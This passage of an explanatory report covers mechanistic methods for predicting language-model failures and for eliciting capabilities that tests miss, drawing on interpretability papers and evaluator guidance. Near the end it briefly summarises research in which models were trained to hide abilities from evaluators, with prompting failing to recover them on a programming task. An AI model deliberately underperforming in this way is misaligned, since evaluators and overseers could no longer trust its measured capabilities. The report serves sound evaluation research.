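| Large models handle new formats better because they reuse circuits | Inferred | De Varda and colleagues found a correlation, which has other possible causes |
| Borrowed routines fail more often than dedicated ones would | Inferred | Comparisons between models with different tasks, data and sizes |

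The last inference also depends on what the model would have done without the borrowed routine. A model needs enough examples to form a dedicated mechanism. Calendar questions may be common enough in ordinary text for that, so it makes sense to ask whether Llama would have done better with one. Sums with answers that are always 1 too high are so rare that a dedicated mechanism would have little chance to form. For tasks like that, the realistic alternative to an unreliable borrowed routine may be a model that can't do the task at all.

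## Predicting failures from a model's internal activity

Developers can't test a model on every input users will give it. If they know which mechanism produces its right answers, they could instead check whether that mechanism is working on a new input, and distrust the answer if it isn't. One such check, from De Varda and colleagues, measures how strongly a sum engages the digit circuit.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) introduced two more general checks. On unfamiliar inputs, the better of the two usually predicted errors more accurately than the model's own confidence did. Later results for code and long written reasoning are much less consistent.

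### Familiar and altered inputs

Huang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Names | Give the name that appears only once in a sentence |
| Price tag | Decide whether a price lies between two limits |
| Cities | Name the country a city is in |
| Multiple choice | Answer questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects |
| Harry Potter | Obey an instruction not to answer questions about the books |

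They then altered the inputs in ways that lowered the model's accuracy but shouldn't change how to solve the task, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs. Rephrasing the name questions, for example, lowered accuracy from 98% to 71%. They aimed to tell the remaining right answers from the wrong ones using methods fitted only to familiar inputs.

### Two methods on the price-tag task

A typical question gives an item's price as $7 and asks whether it costs between $5 and $10. Earlier research found that another model, Alpaca, checks the price against the lower limit and against the upper limit, and answers yes only if both checks pass. Counterfactual simulation tests whether a model still makes these checks on a new question.

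1. A training procedure looks for the small part of the residual stream that carries each check. Swapping that part between two questions should change the answer as the two checks predict. The procedure uses only questions that the model answers correctly.
2. The researcher asks a new question, perhaps with prices in lira. If the model answers yes, both checks should have passed.
3. The researcher copies the activity for the first check into a dollar question where that check failed, such as whether $6 is between $8 and $12. The model originally answered no, and should now answer yes.
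4. The researcher repeats this with other familiar questions and with the second check. The score is the share of copies that produce the predicted answer.

A low score suggests that the model didn't reach its answer to the lira question by the usual method. The researcher doesn't need to know the right answer.

Value probing reads the same small part of the activity without copying it anywhere. A simple classifier, again trained on questions the model answered correctly, predicts whether a check passed or failed. On a new question, the score is the probability the classifier assigns to the more likely result. A score of 0.99 indicates a clear pass or fail, while 0.55 means the activity is close to the boundary between them.

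### Results on altered inputs

Huang and colleagues measured each method by its AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.3. Matching each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

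The table compares the two methods with an ordinary probe and with the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own output. The ordinary probe learns from examples of right and wrong answers and reads the activity at the last token of the prompt. Huang and colleagues tried four versions of confidence, and the table shows the best one for each row.

| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
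|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price tag, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Price tag, typos | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Names, in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Names, rephrased | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| Cities, other language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities, new examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, new option labels | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
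| Multiple choice, distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation improves average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines, which matches its lead of about 0.14 over the simplest version of confidence. Its average lead is about 0.10 over the best version in each row, which a developer couldn't choose in advance.

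Familiar inputs are a poor test, as the ordinary probe's results show. On price questions in dollars, it scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, but the probe's score fell to 0.627 with the new currency. A probe can learn any pattern that accompanies errors in its training examples, including ones that disappear when the wording changes.

Counterfactual simulation was also more reliable than confidence when the task was harder. In one version of the city task, the prompt included two example cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

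Using internal activity to predict failures helped little on multiple-choice questions when "Alfa" and "Bravo" replaced the labels A and B. The known mechanism covers only how the model selects an option, not how it works out an answer in algebra or law. On longer Harry Potter passages, internal activity predicted failures less well than the model's confidence did.

Observing a model's internal activity, without causal experiments, is sometimes enough to predict its behaviour. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to judge whether brackets balanced, and could predict their behaviour on unfamiliar strings from their attention alone. But this was a toy task, and the ordinary probe's failures in Llama show that observation can also mislead.

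### When a working mechanism still gives a wrong answer

Counterfactual simulation tests whether the model has a clear value for each check, but not whether that value is right. If the model misread a price of 12 lira as 7, it could clearly represent the price as below a limit of 10, and its wrong answer would get a high score.

The error can also come after the part being tested. When Llama-3.1-8B reaches the right total but names the wrong month, a test of its addition circuit alone would not predict the error. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in choosing among competing values. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe of its final layer could still identify the right one 74% of the time.

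Huang and colleagues found that some activity in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model easily computes the values this activity represents, whether or not its final answer is right. So researchers who find activity that strongly affects the answer still need to test whether it predicts errors.

### The same methods on computer code

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied both methods to a more practical problem. They had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge whether each was correct. They then tried to predict which judgments were right.

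The table shows the average AUC-ROC for methods fitted to programs in one language and tested on programs in another.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder-30B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.643 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| Value probing | 0.728 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.728 | 0.691 |

For Qwen, value probing did as well as counterfactual simulation and significantly better than the alternatives that didn't use a causal mechanism. For gpt-oss, neither method was significantly better than the best alternative.

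The methods did worse when Campos and colleagues fitted them to competition programming problems and then tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries. For Qwen, every trained method scored below 0.5, while confidence scored 0.552.

Much of the methods' success came from identifying problems on which the model tends to judge badly. When ranking judgments of different programs for the same problem, all the trained methods scored only about 0.62 for Qwen after a change of language. They are therefore more useful for deciding which problems need extra checks than for choosing the best of several programs.

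Campos and colleagues also confirmed that part of a model's internal activity can control its answer without predicting its errors well. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the chosen part of the activity changed the judgment as intended more than 90% of the time, but value probing in those layers predicted errors no better than a probe of randomly chosen directions.

### Circuit stability

The methods described so far score individual answers. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, instead compares the circuits a model uses for different parts of a task. A model that adds by one general method should use much the same circuit for short and long numbers.

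Sun first divides a task into groups of problems. For each group, he estimates how much removing each connection in the model would change its performance, and ranks the connections by importance. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well the rankings for two groups agree, with 1 meaning that they are identical. A model is circuit stable if

average ρ between groups > ε

for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers, where ε is a chosen threshold.

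Sun compared 64 groups of sums in Gemma-2-2B, with one to eight digits in each number. Linking groups whose correlation was at least 0.6 produced about five families. Sums with the longer number first fell into a different family from sums with the longer number second, although the order doesn't change the answer. In some cases, swapping the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers grew.

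To tell whether a change of circuit is a fault, a researcher must know which problems ought to share a method. Sun gave Phi-1.5 logical expressions such as "not (True)", where brackets don't affect the result. The model used different circuits with and without brackets, and adding them lowered its performance by 40%. When expressions also contained "and", brackets could change the result. The model again used different circuits, as it should, and its performance stayed about the same.

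This is better evidence that circuit differences accompany uneven performance than that they can predict it. Finding the circuit for a group of problems requires running the model on examples from that group, and measuring its accuracy on those examples is easier than finding the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues also showed that repeated searches can find different circuits for the same mechanism, so low stability doesn't prove that the model has changed its method.

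### Errors in written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing may use thousands of forward passes to reach one answer. Even if its mechanism for individual sums works every time, the final answer can still be wrong because of a bad plan or a misread question.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by checking one written step at a time in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They traced how features influenced one another during each step in Llama 3.1 8B, using substitute MLP blocks much as Lindsey and colleagues did for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from properties of the resulting graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

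| Task | Best alternative (AUC-ROC) | Graph method (AUC-ROC) | Right steps flagged when catching 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 37% |
| School maths problems | 0.626 | 0.702 | 80% |

The method clearly detects something that confidence and ordinary probes miss. But on school maths problems, a developer trying to catch nearly all the errors would also have to recheck most of the correct steps. The graph patterns that indicated errors also differed between kinds of task. Zhao and colleagues think the method needs too much computation for routine use and present it as a way to study errors.

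An ordinary probe can detect a mistake very well if the mistake is already in the text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe trained on Qwen2.5-3B's internal activity for only 20 problems scored about 0.95 at telling wrong solutions from right ones. It flagged a solution that used 30 as the number of days in a week, even though the model had rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The probe worked less well on subjects other than mathematics.

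Detecting an earlier mistake doesn't reveal whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into arithmetic problems and tested small Qwen and Llama models. Their probes detected the inserted errors with an AUC-ROC above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting which of those errors would make the final answer wrong. When the researchers asked a model to recheck its work after a probe's warning, the model changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as it corrected wrong ones.

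Predictions made before a model starts writing become less reliable as the model reasons for longer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to predict whether gpt-oss-20b would solve mathematics problems. When they raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUC-ROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe still scored 0.76, so some of the information remained in a form the linear probe couldn't extract.

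For reasoning models, it is also unclear whether adding internal activity to confidence improves predictions much. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem would also solve altered versions of it. In early trials with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe of internal activity was right up to 58% of the time and a classifier using confidence during the written reasoning up to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are uncertain by several points. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, on school maths, adding internal activity to confidence and simple features of the problem raised the AUC-ROC by 0.059, but the margin of error included zero.

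### What each method requires

| Method | Information needed | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The probabilities of the model's output | Almost none |
| Ordinary probe | Internal activity; examples of right and wrong answers | Almost none |
| Value probing | Internal activity; a known mechanism; examples of right answers | Almost none |
| Counterfactual simulation | The same, and the ability to change the activity | One run for each familiar question used |
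| Graph of each written step | Substitute MLP blocks; examples of right and wrong steps | A new graph for each step |

The biggest obstacle is that these methods need a known mechanism, so researchers must propose how the model solves the task and then find the relevant activity. Campos and colleagues needed several GPU hours for each layer they searched, and used 16 extra runs per answer for counterfactual simulation. Huang and colleagues didn't try counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because it would take too much computation. An evaluator who can use a model only through its provider's interface usually can't read or change its activity.

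*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) measures the smallest change to a model's internal activity that changes its answer. This requires neither a known mechanism nor answers already marked right or wrong. Right answers tended to withstand larger changes, but in one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the measure distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC-ROC of only 0.62.

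A model's confidence often predicts failures well enough to be the starting point. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes beat output-based measures of uncertainty on questions designed around common misconceptions, but only matched them on ordinary questions. When Campos and colleagues used confidence to predict whether a program was correct, rather than whether the model's judgment was correct, it worked almost as well after a change of language.

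Reading a model's output can be as informative as examining its internal activity. In a test described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, AI agents predicted whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activity did no better than an agent that saw only the transcript.

### What developers and evaluators can do now

Developers can already use these methods to decide which answers need a more thorough check. The methods are best suited to narrow tasks that a model performs many times, such as comparing prices with limits. A developer with access to the model's weights could fit a value probe on familiar questions, then test it on new currencies, languages and wordings. If the probe predicts errors better than the model's confidence does there, the developer could send low-scoring answers to a person or a separate program. A high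 score wouldn't justify skipping checks where a mistake would be serious.

Developers can also use probes to choose between models before any of them answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues sent each problem to a model that the probes predicted would solve it. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this method matched the accuracy of the best single model and cut the cost by up to 70%.

Differences between circuits can suggest what an evaluator should test next. If a model uses different circuits for 12 + 3456 and 3456 + 12, the evaluator should measure its accuracy on both orders instead of assuming that success on one implies success on the other.

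## Bringing out abilities that a test does not show

A model that can answer 44 + 22 but not "quarantaquattro più ventidue fa" would fail a test written only in Italian words. The failure may mean only that the prompt didn't trigger a routine the model has.

Getting a model to show an ability it has is called elicitation. An evaluator can restate the problem, give examples, let the model write out its steps or use tools, or train it lightly. Light training often works very well, which makes it hard to tell whether the model already had the ability or learned it from the training.

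### One sum and four remedies

Each of the four places where an error can arise suggests something different to try first.

| Where the error arises | What to try | For the Italian sum |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the input | Restate the problem | Ask for 44 + 22 |
| Range of the routine | Allow written working or tools | Let the model add in stages or run a program |
| Converting the result | Give examples | Show other sums with answers in Italian words |
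| Override | Train lightly | Train on other Italian sums |

De Varda and colleagues tested direct answers after one worked example, so these remedies are inferences from their results.

The evaluator can find out which conversion fails by putting only the question or only the answer in digits. If the model is right when only the question is in digits, it probably has trouble reading the words. If it is right when only the answer is in digits, it probably has trouble writing "sessantasei", and a few more examples might be enough to fix that. When the evaluator rewrites the sum, though, success shows only that the model can add, because the model has to do the rewriting itself to show that it can handle Italian sums.

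The range is unlikely to matter for 44 + 22, but it might matter for adding three three-digit numbers. In that case, the model could write down the sum of the first two before adding the third.

Light training is the hardest remedy to interpret, because the model might learn Italian number words from it. An evaluator could leave every number in the forties out of the training sums, then test the model on sums that use those numbers. If the model got these sums right, it must already have been able to read the words for those numbers.

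### Tracking objects in boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examines what light training changes inside a model, using a task with no arithmetic called entity tracking. Llama-7B, a model from 2023, received descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and then had to complete "Box F contains the". It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions with further training on arithmetic scored 82%.

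Llama-7B does the task with 72 attention heads, in four steps.

1. At the first mention of Box F, some heads collect information from the surrounding clause.
2. At "Box F" in the question, a second group uses this information to detect the position of the right object in the text.
3. At the last word, a third group passes the position on.
4. A fourth group attends to the object at that position and copies "apple".

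To confirm that the middle groups carry a position, Prakash and colleagues copied the groups' activity from a question about the third box in one list into a question about the first box in another. The model then tended to name the third object in the second list. The researchers inferred the first group's role only from what its heads attend to.

They then tested the same 72 heads in the further-trained models, holding all other heads at their average outputs.

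| Model | Further training | Whole model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, through all the weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less. After arithmetic training, the original circuit alone did better than the whole of Llama-7B had before the training. A separate search in each of the two arithmetic models found a larger circuit of 175 heads, which included most of the original heads. The additional heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

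Prakash and colleagues also copied activity from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B while the models processed the same prompt. Copying the fourth group's output made Llama-7B as accurate as the arithmetic models. This is weak evidence, because that output already contains the answer, as in the repairs that copied neuron activity between formats. Copying the third group's output also raised Llama-7B's accuracy substantially. This is better evidence, because Llama-7B's own heads could have used the improved position to find the object.

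Arithmetic training therefore strengthened a circuit that the model already had and added more heads to it. The comparison covers only attention heads, since the researchers left every MLP block in place. Llama-7B also scored far above chance before the training, so it never appeared to lack the ability. Prakash and colleagues studied one task and three further-trained models, and they don't claim that training always works this way.

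### How few parameters are enough

If a model already has most of what it needs, a very small change should be enough to bring an ability out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tests this by training a few randomly chosen parameters and comparing the result with training the whole model:

share of gap recovered = (score after light training − original score) / (score after full training − original score)

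For example, if a model scores 40% at first and 80% after full training, light training that brings it to 60% recovers half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across several tasks and families of models, the share recovered rose along an S-shaped curve with the number of parameters trained.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to solve 91% of the school maths problems in GSM8K by changing only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. That is far too little to describe how to solve such problems, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed.

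This result came from reinforcement learning. Training models to imitate worked answers instead required changes 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance, so the count depends on the training method as well as the model. A low count is good evidence that an ability was easy to bring out, but a high count may only mean that nobody has found a training method that gives a lower one.

Researchers can also measure the change by the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that a few kilobytes can be enough for strong performance in mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. But after only the initial training on general text, models often needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes for strong performance. Later training cut this to less than a kilobyte.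 A gigabyte program could teach a model a great deal, so finding a program that works doesn't by itself show that the model nearly had the ability already.

### Revealing and teaching

Two models can have equal scores both before and after training, even though one already had the ability and the other had to learn it. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish the two cases by measuring how much a model learns during training.

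Their measure counts surprise in bits. A right answer to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one to which it gave 1/2 costs 1 bit. They add up the cost of each training answer just before the model trains on it, then subtract what the same number of new answers would cost after training:

excess description length = total cost of the n training answers − n × average cost of a new answer after training

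Suppose encoding the answers to four training examples takes 3, 1, 1 and 1 bits with one model, and 3, 3, 2 and 2 bits with another. After training, a new answer takes 1 bit with either model, so four would take 4 bits. The first model needed only one example to find out what to do and has learned 6 − 4 = 2 bits, while the second has learned 10 − 4 = 6 bits.

One example can be enough when the model only has to choose among things it can already do. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single worked example shows which kind of reply the task requires. Learning a new skill with many parts takes more examples, because the model has to see every part. If the skill has ten parts and each example shows one of them, chosen at random with equal probability, the model needs about 29 examples on average to see them all.

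The amount learned per example should therefore fall from the start when training reveals an ability, but may rise at first when training teaches one. Answer formats can hide this difference. A model quickly learns to begin with "The answer is", which makes training look as if it is revealing an ability even if the model still has to learn how to find the answer. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

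They also report that teaching a model a skill first, such as multiplication written with an operator, reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100. Prior knowledge can thus turn a task that a model has to learn into one that only needs bringing out. Reuse of a multiplication circuit could explain this, but the measure is based on the model's predictions and can't show how the model makes them.

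*Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same contrast in arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large fraction of a model's best performance.

### Whether unassembled parts count as an ability

On one definition, a model can add if it contains any circuit that adds, even if that circuit is never active. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives this as one way to make claims about abilities precise. People who accept this definition can take success after very little training as proof that the model already had the ability, since so little training could hardly have created it.

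The opposing view is that a circuit for addition is only part of the ability to answer sums written in Italian. The model also needs parts that read the words and write the total, and these have to be connected. The backtracking signal in Llama-3.1-8B is also only part of an ability, since it doesn't make that model backtrack.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a practical criterion based on what a model can produce with limited attempts and computation. Training reveals an ability if it makes behaviour already possible within those limits more frequent, and creates one if it makes new behaviour possible within them. The distinction is difficult to draw when a behaviour requires several improbable steps in a row, because ordinary sampling rarely gets through them all.

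Their analysis also explains why revealing an ability can look like creating one. In reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If R is the reward for an answer and β is the strength of the penalty, the best achievable balance between a right answer a and a wrong answer b is

log(new probability of a / new probability of b) = log(old probability of a / old probability of b) + (R(a) − R(b)) / β

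Suppose the model originally gives the right answer 1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The right answer becomes more likely than the wrong one once β falls below about 0.26. The model's top answer then changes from wrong to right, although the model could already produce the right answer. An answer with an original probability of zero would stay at zero whatever the reward.

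*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies a test of this kind to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 school maths problems that it had previously got wrong when always choosing the most likely next token. The original model solved each of them at least once in 64 randomly sampled attempts. Longer training may do more than bring out existing abilities. In another experiment, 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper interprets as a modest improvement in reasoning.

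Sampling the original model is a better way to tell whether training added an ability or brought out an existing one than measuring how much the model changed, because a tiny change could supply the one missing connection between two large parts. If the original model sometimes gets the right answer, training has made an existing ability more dependable. If it never does in many attempts, training may have completed the ability, even if it changed only a few parameters. The original model might also get the right answer by luck, so the evaluator should check its working too.

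The dispute matters less for safety than it may seem. If someone who has a model's weights can add a dangerous ability with 13 parameters, they can use that ability even if it was incomplete before.

### What evaluators recommend

METR (2024), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, divides failures into three kinds by how easily an evaluator could fix them.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator should do |
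|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model ignores a simple answer format | Fix it, or count the attempt as a success |
| Trade-off | The model does mental arithmetic when it could use a program | Fix it during the test, or try to fix it on practice tasks and count any that remain |
| Real | The model fails at mental arithmetic that it can't avoid | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then count any that remain |

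By these rules, a wrong answer to a sum written out in Italian would be a trade-off for a model that could have run a program, and a real failure for one that couldn't. The circuit studies suggest also giving the model the same sum in digits before calling the failure real. METR describes its advice as informed guesses and hadn't tested whether failures fall naturally into these three kinds.

In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which recommends setting a baseline, running a pilot study, checking that the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting method that might help, including written reasoning. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computation would have.

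AISI also belongs to NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes whose members include Japan, the United States and the European Union. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that elicitation can also lead evaluators to overestimate a model's abilities. If they adjust a prompt until the model does well on particular questions, the score may not carry over to others. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, typically 70 to 80% for adjusting the method, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported result. It also recommends that evaluators record the settings they tried and discarded, including how much reasoning they allowed.

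Testers can follow all of this guidance without looking inside the model, but knowing a mechanism can save effort by helping them choose which prompts to try first.

### Claims that a model can't do something

A failed test shows only that the model failed with the methods the evaluator tried. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, points out that it is hard to know whether a better technique would overturn a negative result. A useful report would therefore list the methods, for example by saying that the model failed on sums in Italian written in words and in digits, with examples, with written working, with a program, and after a stated amount of training.

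The number of attempts also matters. If a model fails 64 times out of 64, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. That rate may be too low for a useful calculator, but someone could still exploit a harmful ability by trying repeatedly.

Prompting alone may not bring out a hidden ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities and then tried to recover them. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only further training recovered the most resistant model's abilities. Models that fail to use a routine may be easier to help than models trained to hide one. Still, the result shows that an evaluator who can't train a model has weaker grounds for saying what the model can't do.

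Evidence from inside a model can strengthen or weaken the claim that it lacks an ability. If researchers can move a correct total from the model's processing of a question about months into its processing of a written sum, it would be premature to say that the model can't calculate the total. When an exact count seems to be missing from the model, as with very long lists of identical items, rewording the question is less likely to help. Even then, the claim should cover only direct answers.

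### Claims that a model can do something reliably

Successful elicitation shows that a model can do a task under particular conditions, but most users won't recreate those conditions. A model that gets an Italian sum right on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of getting it right at least once in 64 attempts, but a user who asks only once has a 95% chance of getting a wrong answer. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to state whether a score is the best of several attempts or the average, and to make reliability tests resemble actual use.

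Light training raises a similar problem, since the trained model isn't the one people were using before. It may also have got worse at something else. When Yan and colleagues trained a model on sums in arbitrary symbols, for instance, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell. The developer should test the trained model on both the old and new formats.

If a model can solve sums written out in Italian only after rewriting them in digits, the developer can build that step into the product and test the model with it. Without that step, the developer can claim reliable addition only for sums written in digits.
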